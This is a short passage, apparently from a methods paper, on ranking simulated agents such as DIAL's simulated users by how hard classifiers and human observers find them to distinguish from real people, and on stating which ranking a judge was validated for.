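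Ranking agents by how hard they are to distinguish from people requires a fresh classifier for each agent, trained on true labels rather than human opinions. Human observers can serve as an additional detector, as they did for DIAL's simulated users, but they may miss differences that a classifier finds. An agent can do well on this ranking and badly on one based on human opinions, or the reverse, so evaluators should state which ranking they validated the judge for.
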